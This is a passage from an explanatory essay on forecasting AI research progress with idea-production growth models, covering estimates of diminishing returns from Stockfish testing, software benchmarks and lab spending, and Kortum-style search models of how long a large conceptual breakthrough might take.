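Starting from a past insight avoids this difficulty, because the units cancel along with β. But the forecaster needs a good precedent, and lists of AI's great advances are short and disputed. The uncertainty then comes from judging which insights are alike, instead of from a parameter that economists have at least tried to measure.

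### Why steady growth hides λ and β

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found that many measures of AI progress, including patents, publications and benchmark results, grew exponentially at roughly constant rates over long periods. Such regular growth makes it easier to forecast progress but harder to learn what causes it.

In Jones's equation, knowledge can grow at a steady rate only if λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of knowledge. Suppose both grow at 20% a year. The equation then fits perfectly whether λ and β are both 1, both 0.5 or both 0.1. Another fifty years of the same growth would not show which pair is right, because their predictions differ only when the growth changes.

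| λ and β | Growth of knowledge just after effort doubles overnight | Growth of knowledge five years after effort stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 40% | 10% |
| Both 0.5 | 28% | 13% |
| Both 0.1 | 21% | 18% |

While research effort grows at a steady rate, a forecaster needs only the ratio of λ to β, which the data are enough to estimate. The separate values matter if effort levels off around 2030, or if AI suddenly multiplies each researcher's productivity.

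*Estimating Idea Production*, a survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, illustrates the problem with data on American productivity and the number of researchers. The logarithms of the two series have a correlation of 0.974, which reduces 67 years of data to the equivalent of about three for separating λ from β. The survey's estimates are 5.4 for β and 1.3 for λ, with standard errors of about 2.5 and 0.8. The estimate of the ratio λ/β is much more precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, provided that λ is above zero.

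That proviso matters because the survey could not rule out a λ of zero at the usual level of statistical significance. A λ of zero would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Cumulative effort would then equal the number of years elapsed, and calendar time would be the right measure after all. Almost everyone believes that more researchers bring discoveries sooner, but that belief rests mostly on common sense, and the American record supports it only weakly.

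### Estimates for AI and other software

Before the survey, Besiroglu had tried to measure diminishing returns in machine learning. In his 2020 thesis, he fitted a growth model to results on 93 benchmarks and found that research productivity was falling.

Indirect evidence supports the same conclusion. The average paper in long-established AI journals has more authors and more references than it did in the 1980s, and both numbers have risen faster among prominent preprints. Researchers may need bigger teams because each has more to learn before reaching the frontier. But pressure to publish could also increase the number of authors per paper, since researchers who share authorship more widely can put their names on more papers.

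The best data come from computer chess, where the developers of Stockfish, an open-source program, test proposed changes on a public platform. The survey used the number of tests per day as research effort and converted the program's rising strength into a measure of efficiency. Effort and progress did not change together, so the survey could estimate λ and β separately. It put λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 for r.

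A common shortcut estimates r by dividing the growth rate of progress by that of effort. For Stockfish this gives 55% divided by 23%, or 2.4, which is almost three times the survey's estimate. The shortcut is exact only when both rates are steady, and it can be badly wrong when λ is small. The chess estimate has its own weakness, because people may run more tests when a line of work already looks promising, in which case progress would also cause effort.

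For four other kinds of software, the survey had only an average rate of progress over several years. It measured research effort by the number of people publishing on each subject. It then updated a deliberately vague prior for r, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from about 0.03 to 37.5. The last column below applies the wait formula to each result, assuming the number of authors grows 20% a year.

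| Software | Efficiency doubled every | Median r (90% range) | Years to quadruple efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 4.8 (2.9 to 8.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 4.4 (1.9 to 15) |
| Logic solvers | 2 years | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 2.0 (1.0 to 5.4) |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 6.4 (2.2 to 28) |

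Logic solvers check whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under simple constraints. In reinforcement learning, a system is more efficient when it needs less practice.

All four medians are above the 0.25 to 0.32 estimated for the American economy, so for the same amount of progress, ideas seem to have become harder to find more slowly in software than in the economy as a whole. But the ranges are wide, and they cover only the uncertainty within the model. Each field has only one observation, so we can't check whether the model fits. The separate parameters are even less certain. For computer vision, the 90% range for β is 0.22 to 4.05.

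### What the newer estimates add

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended the method to language models, using the number of papers to represent research effort. Their central estimates of r for vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

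Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that did not depend on papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year (a 3.7-fold rise each year), and its staff grew at about 0.85. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power a weight of 0.67, roughly its share of research costs, and staff the remaining 0.33, so total research effort grew at about 1.15. The efficiency of training language models grew at about 1.1, so r is about 1.1/1.15, or 0.96.

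Both methods leave out research from outside the field or company they count. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, shortcuts that let information skip layers of a network, which owe much to computer vision. A count of papers about language would miss that work. Counting OpenAI's staff likewise leaves out the university research the company learned from. Since university research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r.

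The choice of input can matter more than the statistical method. Douglas and Verstyuk found that AI patents and publications doubled about every ten years, while computing resources doubled about every two. Dividing the same rate of progress by the growth of publications therefore gives an r five times as high as dividing it by the growth of computing. A forecaster has to combine each estimate of r with the growth of the input used to estimate it. Combining an r based on publications with the growth of computing would make the predicted wait far too short.

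Estimates of progress itself differ by nearly as much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast algorithms for language models improve. They range from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models to tenfold a year for everything developers do to improve a model. Dividing each by Ho and Whitfill's growth rate for effort gives r values of 0.35 and 2.0. The growth of effort since 2025 is even harder to estimate, because no laboratory has published how much of its research budget it spends on running AI systems that do research.

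Most of this work is about whether AI could set off an explosion in its own progress, where the critical value of r is 1. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, progress would speed up with r above 1 and slow down with r below 1. There is no such threshold for finding a missing insight. Raising r from 0.9 to 1.1 could determine whether an explosion happens, but it shortens the wait for a given rise in knowledge by less than a fifth.

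One adjustment from that debate does apply here. Ho and Whitfill point out that if AI multiplied the number of researchers while computing power for experiments stayed fixed, only the labour part of research effort would grow. With their weights, this cuts the effective r by a factor of three and brings all their estimates below 1. Similarly, if computing power stopped growing during a search by human researchers, a 20% annual rise in their number would raise total effort by only about 6.6% a year, and the wait for a distant insight would roughly triple. The wait would increase less if, as Sutskever believes, new ideas need little hardware.

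AI's contribution to research is not yet large enough to sustain the acceleration by itself. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with an index based on many benchmarks, and calculate that each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for that to happen. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% since the launch of coding agents, though it has been increasing. Until it reaches 15%, forecasters can keep treating growth in people and computing power as the main source of progress.

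A β measured in one field may also leave out help from other fields. A 2026 paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek extends semi-endogenous growth models to networks of technologies that improve one another. For example, better chips can speed up software research, and better software can speed up chip design. Chan and colleagues report the paper's finding that fast enough automation of chip and software research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks were hard to automate. In the search for a missing insight, ideas within one approach might quickly get harder to find while discoveries elsewhere keep making further progress possible, as faster processors did for neural networks.

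### Small gains and one large step

Almost all the estimates for AI measure efficiency, the computing power needed for something AI can already do. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computing needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Those efficiency gains helped developers build much better models. But if language models lack something essential, training them could come to need another 700 times less computing without supplying it.

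The chess engine Stockfish shows that a record of small gains can be a poor predictor of a large one. In 2020 its developers replaced its handwritten rules for judging positions with a small neural network, and its efficiency jumped. The model in *Estimating Idea Production* allowed for sudden jumps, but its simulations seldom produced one that large. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho tested the model by fitting it to the early data and predicting the rest, and they made sure the early data included 2020. Without that year, which a forecaster working in 2019 could not have included, the fitted model treated progress as almost free of jumps.

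That estimate was also based on the wrong effort. The programmer Yu Nasu had designed the network for shogi, a Japanese game related to chess. None of the thousands of Stockfish tests that went into improving the old approach had helped find the new one. Once somebody brought the network to chess, the testing platform helped developers adopt and improve it. An r based on those tests describes how well the chess programmers refined their program, but it may be a poor guide to how often they would find a new approach.

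Large jumps seem to be rare in machine learning too. In *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023), written for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Jaime Sevilla fitted a power law to records in speedrunning, the hobby of finishing video games as fast as possible, and then applied the same approach to machine-learning benchmarks. They concluded that sudden large improvements were unlikely but could not be ruled out. However, benchmark records are an imperfect measure of insight. A method based on one large idea can start out below the record and pass it only after years of refinement, so that the records show only a series of small gains.

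Some kinds of progress also run out sooner than others. Cunningham and colleagues note that if the low-level code that runs a model on its chips is already 50% efficient, nobody can improve it by more than a factor of two. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and least with work whose results take many, such as designing new architectures. If so, AI assistance could raise the measured r for the whole field while helping much less with the search for a new paradigm.

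Large steps may also require more resources. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (May 2025), Josephson reported that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most computing power to find and validate. Sutskever's examples of AlexNet and the transformer are consistent with this, because coming up with an idea can take far fewer resources than confirming it. The resources needed for a conceptual step therefore depend on whether the forecaster counts it as found when it is proposed or when it is confirmed.

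### Ideas as draws from a distribution

Search models can account for both small gains and large steps in one theory. In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum modelled research as a series of random draws. Each draw produces an idea of some quality, and the field uses the best one so far. Suppose the qualities follow a Pareto distribution, where the chance that a draw is better than x is x^(−β). The best of N draws then tends to grow in proportion to N^(1/β). Jones's model has the same relation between effort and knowledge when λ is 1. In Kortum's model, the higher β is, the rarer outstanding ideas are compared with good ones.

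The chance that the next draw sets a new record does not depend on β. After N draws, it is 1/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. A field that has made N draws therefore has an even chance of setting a new record within another N, which is Lindy's rule with time measured in research effort.

A missing insight presumably has to do more than edge past the existing record. To beat the best idea so far by a factor m, the field needs another N × m^β draws for an even chance. If total draws grow at a rate g, the median wait is

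ln(1 + m^β)/g

This formula follows from Kortum's assumptions, though he did not use his model to estimate when a missing insight will arrive. The table applies the formula to a field whose total draws grow at 20% a year.

| Improvement over the best existing idea | Median wait, β = 0.5 | Median wait, β = 1 | Median wait, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any improvement | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
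| 10% better | 3.6 years | 3.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 4 times as good | 5.5 years | 8.0 years | 20.9 years |
| 10 times as good | 7.1 years | 12.0 years | 34.5 years |

Diminishing returns hardly affect the wait for a small improvement but largely determine the wait for a large one. How often a field makes small improvements is therefore weak evidence about when it will make a large one. Two fields with β at 0.5 and 3 could set records equally often, yet their waits for a tenfold leap would differ by 27 years. The size of past improvements is better evidence than their frequency, because a low β produces more large jumps.

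The Pareto distribution is an optimistic assumption. If quality has a thinner tail, such as an exponential one, the best of N draws grows only with the logarithm of N. Doubling the quality of the best idea then requires squaring the number of draws, so a field that has made a million draws would need a trillion. Research growing at 20% a year would take about 69 years to reach that number, and the next doubling would take twice as long.

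Such fields can avoid this problem by combining old ideas, as in Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth*. Each new ingredient doubles the number of possible combinations, so the best idea improves in proportion to the number of ingredients rather than its logarithm. This requires researchers to evaluate the combinations, which soon become far too numerous for people to check one at a time. AI systems that test ideas using few resources could evaluate many more, though still only a tiny fraction.

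The most valuable combinations might also join fields that have little to do with each other. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), firms use human researchers and AI to combine research fields that lie at different distances from each other. On the model's steady growth path, where the price of AI stays constant relative to wages, firms keep combining fields at the same distance, so more research alone would not lead them to combine more distant ones. If the missing insight requires such a combination, the total amount of research could be a poor guide to how long it will take, although cheaper AI might change which combinations firms attempt.

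In Kortum's model, researchers also recognise the quality of an idea as soon as they draw it. The field did not do this with the neural networks of the 1990s. It could be overlooking a new paradigm now because an early version scores below language models on every benchmark the field uses.
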